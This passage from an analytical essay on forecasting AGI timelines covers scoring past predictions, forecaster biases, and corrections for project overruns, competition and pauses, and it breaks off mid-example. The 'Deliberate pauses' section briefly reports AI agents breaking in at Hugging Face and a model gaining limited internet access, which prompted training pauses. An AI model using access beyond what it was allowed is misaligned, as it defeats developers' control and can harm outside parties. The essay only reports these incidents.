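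The logarithmic score of a whole distribution is a sum over years. Each year without AGI adds ln(1 − h), where h is the forecaster's hazard rate for that year, and the year AGI arrives adds ln h. Suppose that from 2027 a forecaster who expects AGI early has a hazard rate of 15% a year, and one who expects it late has a rate of 3%.

| What happens | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Ratio of likelihoods |
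|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2026 | −0.40 | −0.05 | 1.4 to 1 for the late forecaster |
| No AGI by the end of 2036 | −2.03 | −0.36 | 5.3 to 1 for the late forecaster |
| AGI arrives in 2030 | −2.79 | −3.65 | 2.4 to 1 for the early forecaster |

The late forecaster's lead would not reach 20 to 1 until about the end of 2046, and it would disappear if AGI arrived in 2030. Scores from before AGI can therefore reveal a bad forecast only if the forecaster was nearly certain of an early date.

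### Dates that came too early

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop is the nearest thing to a schedule. The organisers suggested that ten people spend two months of the following summer working on the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including the use of language. They were far too optimistic, but they didn't promise a human-level machine by the end of the summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the workshop as one of its five case studies.

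Bolder predictions soon followed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the best-known ones to their sources.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | A really useful artificial brain will take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years |
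| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines will bring about explosive progress in science in 1978 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Researchers will substantially solve AI within a generation |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine will arrive around 1994, give or take 10 years |

Simon's chess prediction is specific enough for an overrun factor to be calculated. He predicted that it would take ten years, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after he spoke, so the factor is 4.

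Simon's 1960 prediction was probably about human-level AI, and it was wrong. Muehlhauser doubts that it was about human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face service. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep it even if machines could do everything.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's predicted date moved sixteen years later, or two years for every year that passed. A forecaster who puts an exponential prior on an unknown hazard rate should also move the date by two years per year.

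In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This was the most extreme prediction of the period, but it may not be genuine. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could travel on the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

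These men were also more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looks at six public predictions from before 1980. All six put AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median for a collection of predictions that runs to the 2010s. If early and late predictions were alike, the chance of all six falling below the median would be (½)⁶, or 1.6%.

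Most failed predictions of AGI came from a few prominent people in the field's first two decades. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, that AI researchers have been promising AGI for seventy years and so nobody should believe them now. Muehlhauser found that optimism about general AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. The collection he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992.

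### When a 10% date passes

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 on when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

The first of these dates, 2022, passed without such a machine, but a calibrated forecaster expects nine out of ten of their 10% dates to pass without the event. A forecaster who gave 10% put the probability of this outcome at 0.9, and a rival who gave 1% put it at 0.99, so the outcome favours the rival by only 1.1 to 1. It doesn't show that the respondents were right either. All 170 of them forecast the same event, so their answers don't count as 170 tests. To find out whether experts' 10% dates are too early, one would need their dates for many different events and check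 whether about a tenth of the events happened in time.

Extending the test to the end of 2026 makes it slightly harder. If the hazard rate implied by the medians is constant between 2022 and 2040, it is 3.2% a year, and the cumulative probability that the machine has arrived reaches 21% by the end of 2026. If it has not arrived by then, the survey's likelihood is 0.79. The likelihood would fall to 0.5 if the machine had still not arrived by the end of 2040, and to 0.1 if it had not arrived by the end of 2075.

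The 2075 date is earlier than the respondents' beliefs imply, because Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 people who ticked "never" when asked for the year with a 90% chance. The next 10% date is 2027, from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked about high-level machine intelligence.

### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, using 95 predictions that researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no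 better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups.

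| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but the groups clearly differ. The cluster still appears, but it is strongest among people who work on AGI and absent among outsiders.

AI Impacts explains that the argument from failed predictions doesn't work either, because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two groups of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions have. Ten-year predictions then make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though people predicted the same way each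 time. So if the failed predictions look like the whole collection, the older predictions must have differed from the newer ones.

Predictors who knew that AGI had a constant hazard rate would always place it the same number of years away, so that pattern doesn't prove ignorance. It counts against predictors only if they should have been learning something in the meantime.

A related claim, known as the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict that exciting technologies will arrive just before they die. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

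AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, which has 65 predictions after removing duplicates and survey averages. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older people would predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted wait is practically zero (−0.017). AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the original observation was about uploading a mind into a computer, which might save someone from death, and that nobody kept the data. Many people do predict AI within their lifetimes, but any young person who expected it in thirty years would do the same.

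The collection's narrow sources limit what anyone can learn from it. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search by machine learning researchers might have found quite different predictions.

### Forecasts that look too late

Since about 2020, the obvious errors have been in the other direction. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report put the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, in the early 2050s. Cotra estimated how much computation training such a system would take by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain or in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected when developers could afford that much,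 counting better algorithms as additional computing power.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the late date mainly to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. She expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by 10.7. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of that error came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year when she had expected a gain of about 30%. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years to close at the rate she expected and 12 at the actual rate.

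Cotra relied on the same study of image recognition that Davidson used to compare research with computing power. By then the task was easy, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more gains remain. She then lowered the study's rate further, because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative system that nobody has built. She admitted that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. The blogger nostalgebraist singled out the estimate as weak, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model used single values where it should have used distributions. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to arrival by the date that is now the typical median forecast.

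Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's date twenty years too late, but AGI hasn't arrived, so this verdict only compares the forecast with later ones. The projected growth rate was definitely wrong. Using the measured rates in Davidson's later, similar model moves its median from 2043 to 2030.

Survey medians for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence have moved earlier, from about 2060 in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. Unless the samples differed, respondents had presumably seen more progress than they expected. The 2042 median is still slightly later than the median of 2040 that Müller and Bostrom reported more than a decade earlier, though theirs was for an easier milestone.

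Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. The best substitute is forecasts of narrower achievements. At an AGI conference in 2009, 21 participants gave a median estimate of 2030 for when a machine could pass third-grade exams, but language models could do so years before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast that AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but it scored 33%.

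The largest recent check on AI forecasts is a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
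| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, and the only clear underestimate was for Cybench. Some forecasters had an advantage on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the scores to 71.7% and 24%.

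The survey's forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. Multiplying the forecasts gives an 11.7% probability that all three would rise, slightly less than the 12.5% from forecasting 50% on each question. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but these results are less impressive than the benchmark forecasts.

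Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found that people with later dates predicted benchmark results just as well, and if anything slightly better, so the forecasters' success on benchmarks is little reason to trust the earlier dates. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

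Few forecasts for 2026 can be scored yet. The questions in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* cover the whole year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of METR's time horizon, but METR's tasks may be too short to settle them. The clearest surprise so far is the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, which Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance. If METR's estimate is right, his forecast scores −3.2, a penalty eight times as large as the early forecaster's if 2026 ends without AGI.

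### Why the errors point in different directions

Forecasts of benchmark performance have tended to be too low, while the failed forecasts of AGI were all too early. Much of this contrast comes from when the forecasts can be checked. A benchmark forecast can prove too low or too high within a year or two, but a forecast that puts AGI too late can't be proven wrong until AGI arrives. So even if most AGI forecasts were too late, all the ones that have failed so far would be too early.

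The two kinds of forecast also come from different periods. Simon's chess prediction was as specific as any benchmark question, but it was thirty years too early. Since 2020, AI has exceeded many forecasts of specific milestones, and researchers have moved their forecasts of general milestones earlier.

Forecasting benchmarks still differs from forecasting AGI, because benchmark forecasters can extrapolate a measured trend and soon find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge best when they have repeated tasks and quick feedback, and AGI forecasters have neither. They also distinguish "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Developers can raise a benchmark score by working on it directly. If AGI needs new ideas, success at forecasting benchmarks is little help in predicting when those ideas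 will come.

Psychological and social explanations may account for some of what is left.

People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make it their career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this makes experts' forecasts decades too early. In predictions made since 2000, the median predicted year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap doesn't prove bias, since AGI researchers might know something that others don't.

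Selection also affects whose forecasts get heard. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. AI Impacts points out in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that about half of the surveys gave later dates, with a typical difference of around a decade.

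Müller and Bostrom's survey shows the same effect. About 65% of attendees of two AGI conferences replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited AI researchers and 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The AGI attendees supplied 42% of the answers, and their median estimate was 2040, while the other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050.

Selection is the best-supported reason to think prominent dates are too early. It can't explain why benchmark forecasts were too low, because the people who made forecasts for 2025 were also unusually optimistic about AI and still underestimated Cybench scores and revenue.

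Researchers have an incentive to predict AGI in twenty years, because that date makes their work sound important without the risk of being proved wrong soon. The heads of AI companies have reasons to name even nearer dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, a date that has now passed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, so his forecast has a year left.

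Sarma and colleagues warn that such forecasts and the companies' spending reinforce each other, so the spending is not independent evidence for the dates. However, there is little direct evidence that the forecasts are distorted. Public statements give earlier dates than survey answers do, but selection would produce the same gap, and the failure of the Maes–Garreau law counts against wishful thinking. An executive with a motive to exaggerate may also have seen results that outsiders haven't.

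**Herding.** Forecasters copy one another, which makes their agreement less informative. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-term questions) and 89 experts explained their forecasts in teams. In the explanations Hadshar quotes, one team thought it might be wise to defer to Cotra, Kurzweil and Metaculus, and also cited Holden Karnofsky's forecast, which drew on expert surveys, Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's prior. The team may therefore have counted Cotra's work, including her low growth rate, twice.

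But herding didn't bring the tournament's superforecasters and experts to agreement. After four months of discussion, the superforecasters' median year for an AI that could pass tests much like those in Metaculus's harder question was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament.

**Anchoring** keeps people's estimates too close to a number they have just seen. The 2025 survey gave forecasters a current revenue figure of $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which closes only 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. Anchoring thus explains part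 of the error, but it does not always bias forecasts in the same direction. An outdated starting value makes a growth forecast too low, while a question that names years in the near future can make an AGI forecast too early or too late.

Most of the remaining revenue error came from the growth rate. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Cotra similarly underestimated algorithmic progress, and some Cybench forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend at all. Assuming too little growth accounts for these errors better than any of the social explanations. But extrapolating a steep rise can also make forecasts too high. For SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters reasoned that scores usually climb quickly to the top once they start to rise, and the median forecast was seven points too high.

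## Adjusting an AGI distribution for delays

In the 2020 LessWrong thread, one user described his distribution as Kokotajlo's "plus planning fallacy". He agreed that AI research might be on the right track, but thought AGI could still need a lot of detailed work and large, well-coordinated projects, which people are not very good at. He asked how long the Large Hadron Collider had taken to build. Kokotajlo replied that he had tried to account for the planning fallacy, but probably not enough.

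The argument for such a correction runs as follows:

1. The forecast adds up steps that somebody plans to take.
2. Estimates of that kind run late, and past projects show by what spread of factors.
3. AGI belongs in the same class as those projects.
4. Nobody has already corrected the forecast for delays.
5. The forecaster should therefore stretch the remaining time by the same factors.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but few published forecasts satisfy all four of them.

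### Plans, opinions and trends

Most people who forecast AGI aren't building it. Survey respondents and Metaculus users are more like the observers in the student experiments, whose predicted dates were slightly too late even when they had seen the students' plans. These forecasters can still pick up AI companies' optimism, since much of what outsiders know about the companies comes from the companies themselves.

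Scenarios are closer to plans. Lifland explained on AXRP that a scenario writer who always chooses the most likely next event ends up with too few surprises. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, the writer will leave it out every month, yet the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Kahneman and Tversky blamed unrealistic schedules on the same mistake. But in AI, some of the missing surprises would be breakthroughs, which would make AGI arrive sooner.

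Forecasts based on trends don't add up planned steps, and the trends already contain past delays. Suppose a company always plans to release its next model after six months and always takes eight. A trend measured from the release dates will be eight months per model. Stretching that by another third gives nearly eleven months, longer than any model has taken. A trend can still slow down, for instance because chips run short, but then the forecaster should model the shortage, because records of late railways and theses don't show how large it will be.

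It is also doubtful that AGI belongs with those projects. The forecasts of benchmark scores in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly about right or too low, so if the reference class is recent AI milestones, the typical overrun factor is about 1 or less. But a high benchmark score is a narrow target, whereas AGI has to work reliably at almost everything. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave "actually making it work" as the thing holding back coding agents.

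FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped produce the timelines for *AI 2027*, cites that answer. It forecast that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Project records don't support a correction that large, since the typical overrun is closer to a quarter or a third. The factor of three makes more sense as a disagreement about how difficult the work is.

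### *AI 2027* as a measured overrun

*AI 2027* is the nearest thing to a schedule for AGI because it gives dates and numbers for many intermediate steps. The AI Futures Project uses these to estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then speeds up or slows down the remaining steps to match. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, by the end of 2025, the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026 the group put the pace at 70–90%.

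The overrun factor is 1 divided by the pace. The scenario came out in April 2025 and reaches Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. AI Futures Project divides the 1.75 years by the pace and counts forward from April 2025.

| Pace | Overrun factor | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | March 2027 |
| 75% | 1.33 | August 2027 |
| 65% | 1.54 | December 2027 |
| 60% | 1.67 | March 2028 |

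A single pace hides large differences between the measures. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, but the company's valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. The overall pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gives 58–66%. Treating the 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group didn't want to dominate the result.

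Some of the shortfall comes from a revised starting point. AI Futures Project now believes that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than the group thought at the time. Its estimate for late 2025 is therefore about the same as its old estimate for early 2025, even though AI became more useful in between. The group told a reader that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

The pace may also change. If progress averaged 65% of the scenario's speed up to the end of 2025 and 75% up to mid-August 2026, it ran at about 87% between those dates, though the group had also dropped some old predictions from the later grading. But the group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which would reduce the pace. At a steady 65%, the scenario's climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth, it would run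 from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The most serious limit is that the scenario's date was close to the team's most probable year rather than a median. Lifland told AXRP this, and said that Kokotajlo's median was already later when the scenario came out. Forecasts of AGI are skewed, with most of the probability after the most probable year, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who sets a scenario in that year will usually see events run later than the scenario. An overrun of a third is therefore not good evidence that the forecaster's median is too early.

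### Working out the stretch

Suppose a forecast nevertheless satisfies all the premises. The forecaster believes the time remaining until AGI is lognormal, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 4 years, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 0.9. The 80% interval runs from the median divided by e^(1.28σ) to the median multiplied by e^(1.28σ). This factor is about 3.17, so the interval is 1.3 to 12.7 years.

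The overrun factor is also lognormal, with a median of 1.33 and a σ of 0.4. The median matches the 75% pace in the table, and the σ is a judgement. This gives an 80% interval of 0.8 to 2.2 for the factor and a 24% chance that the work finishes early.

When two independent lognormal quantities are multiplied, their medians multiply and the squares of their σs add:

- new median = 4 × 1.33 = 5.3 years;
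- new σ = √(0.9² + 0.4²) = 0.985;
- new 80% interval = 1.5 to 19 years.

| AGI arrives within | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 4% |
| 2 years | 22% | 16% |
| 4 years | 50% | 39% |
| 10 years | 85% | 74% |
| 20 years | 96% | 91% |

The correction moves the early end of the interval by about three months and the late end by about six years. The late end moves more partly because the correction multiplies the waiting time, which adds more to long waits, and partly because it adds uncertainty. If long projects also tend to overrun by larger factors, the late end moves further. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the remaining time and the overrun factor, the interval becomes 1.2 to 23 years.

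The forecaster should check what the original σ of 0.9 was meant to cover. If it already allowed for unpredictable delays and the forecast left out only the typical delay, the median should move to 5.3 years and σ should stay at 0.9, which gives an interval of 1.7 to 17 years.

A forecaster who isn't sure the argument applies can average the two curves, which is more sensible than choosing between a full correction and none. With equal weights, the chance of AGI within four years is 44% and the median is 4.6 years.

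### The first project to finish

An overrun factor describes one project, but AGI arrives when the first of several projects succeeds. Suppose four companies each have a plan that should take four years, and each company's overrun factor has the distribution above. If the factors are independent, the probability that all four are still working after t years is P(4F > t)⁴, where F is one company's factor. Setting this to one half gives a median of 3.6 years until the first success, so the first company to finish will probably be early even though each company will probably finish late.

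The companies' delays are correlated because the companies buy chips from the same suppliers and use similar methods. The table gives the median wait for the first success at different correlations between the logarithms of the overrun factors.

| Companies | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 years | 5.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 2 | 4.3 years | 4.5 years | 4.8 years |
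| 4 | 3.6 years | 4.0 years | 4.4 years |
| 8 | 3.1 years | 3.6 years | 4.1 years |

With four companies and a correlation of 0.5 between their delays, competition cancels the whole overrun. The true correlation is probably higher. *AI 2027* imagined the leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, but when AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it estimated that the top American companies were only 0–2 months apart. If delays were independent, one of two companies on four-year plans would typically take almost 50% longer than the other. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the typical difference would be nearly 20%, or about a year. Companies that stay within two months of each other must share most of their delays, partly because they copy each other's advances. At a correlation of 0.95, the first of four companies finishes after a median of 4.9 years, so competition removes only about a third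 of the correction.

The table also assumes that all the companies have equally short plans. A company that needs eight years adds little to the chance of success within four.

None of this applies to a forecast that already tracks the best AI in the world, whoever makes it. METR's time horizon and the uplift model both do this, so a forecaster who used either one and then moved the date earlier because of competition would count the competition twice.

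### Stretching one scenario

The transfer argument fits some parts of a mixture better than others. Kokotajlo made a similar point in the 2020 exchange. He thought that if AGI needed fewer than five tenfold increases in computing power, developers could reach it with existing resources. If it needed more than seven, they would need new ideas first. AGI would depend on a huge construction project, the kind that runs late, only if it needed five to seven. He thought this last case was about as likely as AGI arriving very soon, and that ten years was plenty of time for such a project anyway.

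In the three-scenario worked example, only "current methods suffice", which has a weight of 40% and a median in 2030, resembles an engineering plan, so the forecaster stretches only that scenario. The scenario in which AGI needs new ideas has no schedule to overrun, and delays don't affect "never". To stretch the first scenario by 1.33, the forecaster reads its old cumulative probability at three quarters of the elapsed time. Its probability by the end of 2030, four years after the forecast, is therefore 41%, the old figure for three years. The mixture's probability is then 0.4 × 41% + 0.5 × 4%, or 18.4%.

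| Correction | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2035 | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 45% | January 2038 |
| "Current methods" stretched once | 18% | 41% | April 2039 |
| "Current methods" stretched twice | 14% | 35% | October 2040 |
| Everything stretched once | 17% | 37% | September 2041 |

For simplicity, the table uses a fixed factor of 1.33. Including the factor's spread would move the second row's median about half a year later.

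Correcting only the engineering scenario makes the overall median 15 months later, while stretching the whole mixture makes it more than three and a half years later. Most of the extra delay comes from applying records of construction projects that finished late to the date of a scientific discovery. That date may well be too early, but Davidson's priors are a better way to test it.

The third row shows the effect of counting delays twice, which is easy to do by accident. Perez had already set aside five percentage points for the planning fallacy, unknown problems and the doubts of leading researchers. Someone who stretched his distribution would count those delays again. A forecaster also counts delays twice by padding each stage of a plan and then multiplying the total by an overrun factor measured on unpadded plans.

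### Corrections forecasters have already made

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasters' own estimates alongside its models' results, so readers can see the corrections. Lifland's model for *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030. If that means mid-2030, he lengthened the wait by about 40% to account for unknown unknowns. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate.

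In December 2025 he moved his forecast for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, which made the remaining time about a third longer. AI Futures Project says his main reasons were undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085, stretching the tail more than the middle. He made a smaller correction for unknown mistakes than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

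Experience supports his worry about mistakes. With Lifland's median inputs, the group's new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the time-horizon model from *AI 2027* had. AI Futures Project traces the difference to four changes:

- about two years because AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, in part because software improvements get harder to find;
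- about one year because computing power and staff grow more slowly;
- about one year because experiments need computing power as well as researchers;
- about one year from new estimates of the inputs, mainly the growth of the time horizon.

The old model left out obstacles, as optimistic planners do. New evidence explains only a small part of the five-year shift, so the shift reflects flaws in the model more than AI running behind schedule. Corrections can also move forecasts earlier, as in April 2026, when AI Futures Project moved its medians about a year and a half earlier.

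Halstead made his first published correction in August 2026. He found the model's 70% for Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 overconfident, so he cut them to 60% and 80%, which almost doubled the chance of a wait beyond January 2035. If both distributions are roughly lognormal, his median wait rose by about a quarter, from 1.8 to 2.3 years. He had considered factors the model left out that would bring the date forward, including higher spending on data centres than it assumed. He also worried that progress might stall if companies couldn't make AI trustworthy as fast as they made it capable.

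Kokotajlo has been more reluctant to adjust for delays. In December 2025 he kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions, with a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In August 2026 he moved the model's date for Automated Coder one month earlier, because events were moving at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would still bring Automated Coder in mid-2027, before the model's date.

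Anyone correcting a published forecast therefore needs to know whether it has already been corrected. Lifland's mid-2032 date already included a correction, so stretching the wait by 1.33 again gives the summer of 2034 and makes the total wait about 1.8 times as long as the one his model produced.

### OpenAI's deadlines

The premises fit best when a company sets a date for its own work. In October 2025, OpenAI announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In his post naming these goals, its chief executive, Sam Altman, added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

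On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first goal met. The project had a little under a year and, by the company's own account, didn't run late, so its overrun factor was about 1.

We shouldn't read much into this, partly because OpenAI judged the result by its own measurements. Its September definition of an intern covers only clearly specified research tasks that people direct, though some of these would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. From about February to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A stricter examiner could reasonably say the goal had not been reached, in which case the overrun factor is still unknown.

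It is also unclear how confident OpenAI was. Altman's post called the dates goals, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he said on the livestream that meeting them was "plausible". The Information reported a firmer version from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as a prediction. A company has done better than expected if it meets a date it considered only plausible, but not if it was almost sure of meeting it.

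The second goal shows why a correction should stretch only the time that remains. In October 2025, multiplying the 29 months to the end of March 2028 by 1.33 would have given January 2029. By September 2026, fewer than 19 months were left, and the same multiplier gives October 2028. Keeping January 2029 would add a delay for months when, according to OpenAI, the work stayed on schedule. If that claim is too generous, the later date may be better.

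### Deliberate pauses

A project can also finish late because someone decides to slow it down. This isn't a planning error, and past overruns are a poor guide to how often it will happen with AI. In 2026 there were several examples:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July.
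- In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length in its title.
- Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November.

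These pauses were short. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is about 3% of a four-year wait, while an overrun factor of 1.33 adds 16 months. Pauses also delay research by less than their full length. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the models' share of computing power fell by a further 59% within a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. The company may extend the delay if its security hasn't improved enough by January.

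When one company pauses alone, its rivals can carry on. If they are no more than two months behind, even a year's pause by the leader would delay the first AGI by only about two months. A pause that covers everyone delays the first AGI by much more, however many companies are competing.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Their endorsements made a shared pause easier to imagine but don't commit them to slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law would make all companies comply.

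### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The survey question about high-level machine intelligence is conditional too, since it rules out major disruption to science. To get the probability that AGI will actually exist by a given year, a forecaster has to add the slowdowns back in:

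1. List the possible slowdowns, including none, and give each a probability.
2. Estimate when each would begin and how long it would delay AGI, which may be less than the pause itself.
3. For each slowdown, keep the conditional curve up to the start, hold it flat for the length of the delay, and then let it continue.
4. Average the resulting curves, using the probabilities from step 1 as weights.

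As an invented example, suppose the conditional forecast is the lognormal one with a median of 4 years and a σ of 0.9. The forecaster gives a 60% chance to no significant slowdown, 25% to a slowdown that delays AGI by one year, 10% to a five-year delay, and 5% to a permanent ban. Any slowdown would begin a year from now and affect every company.

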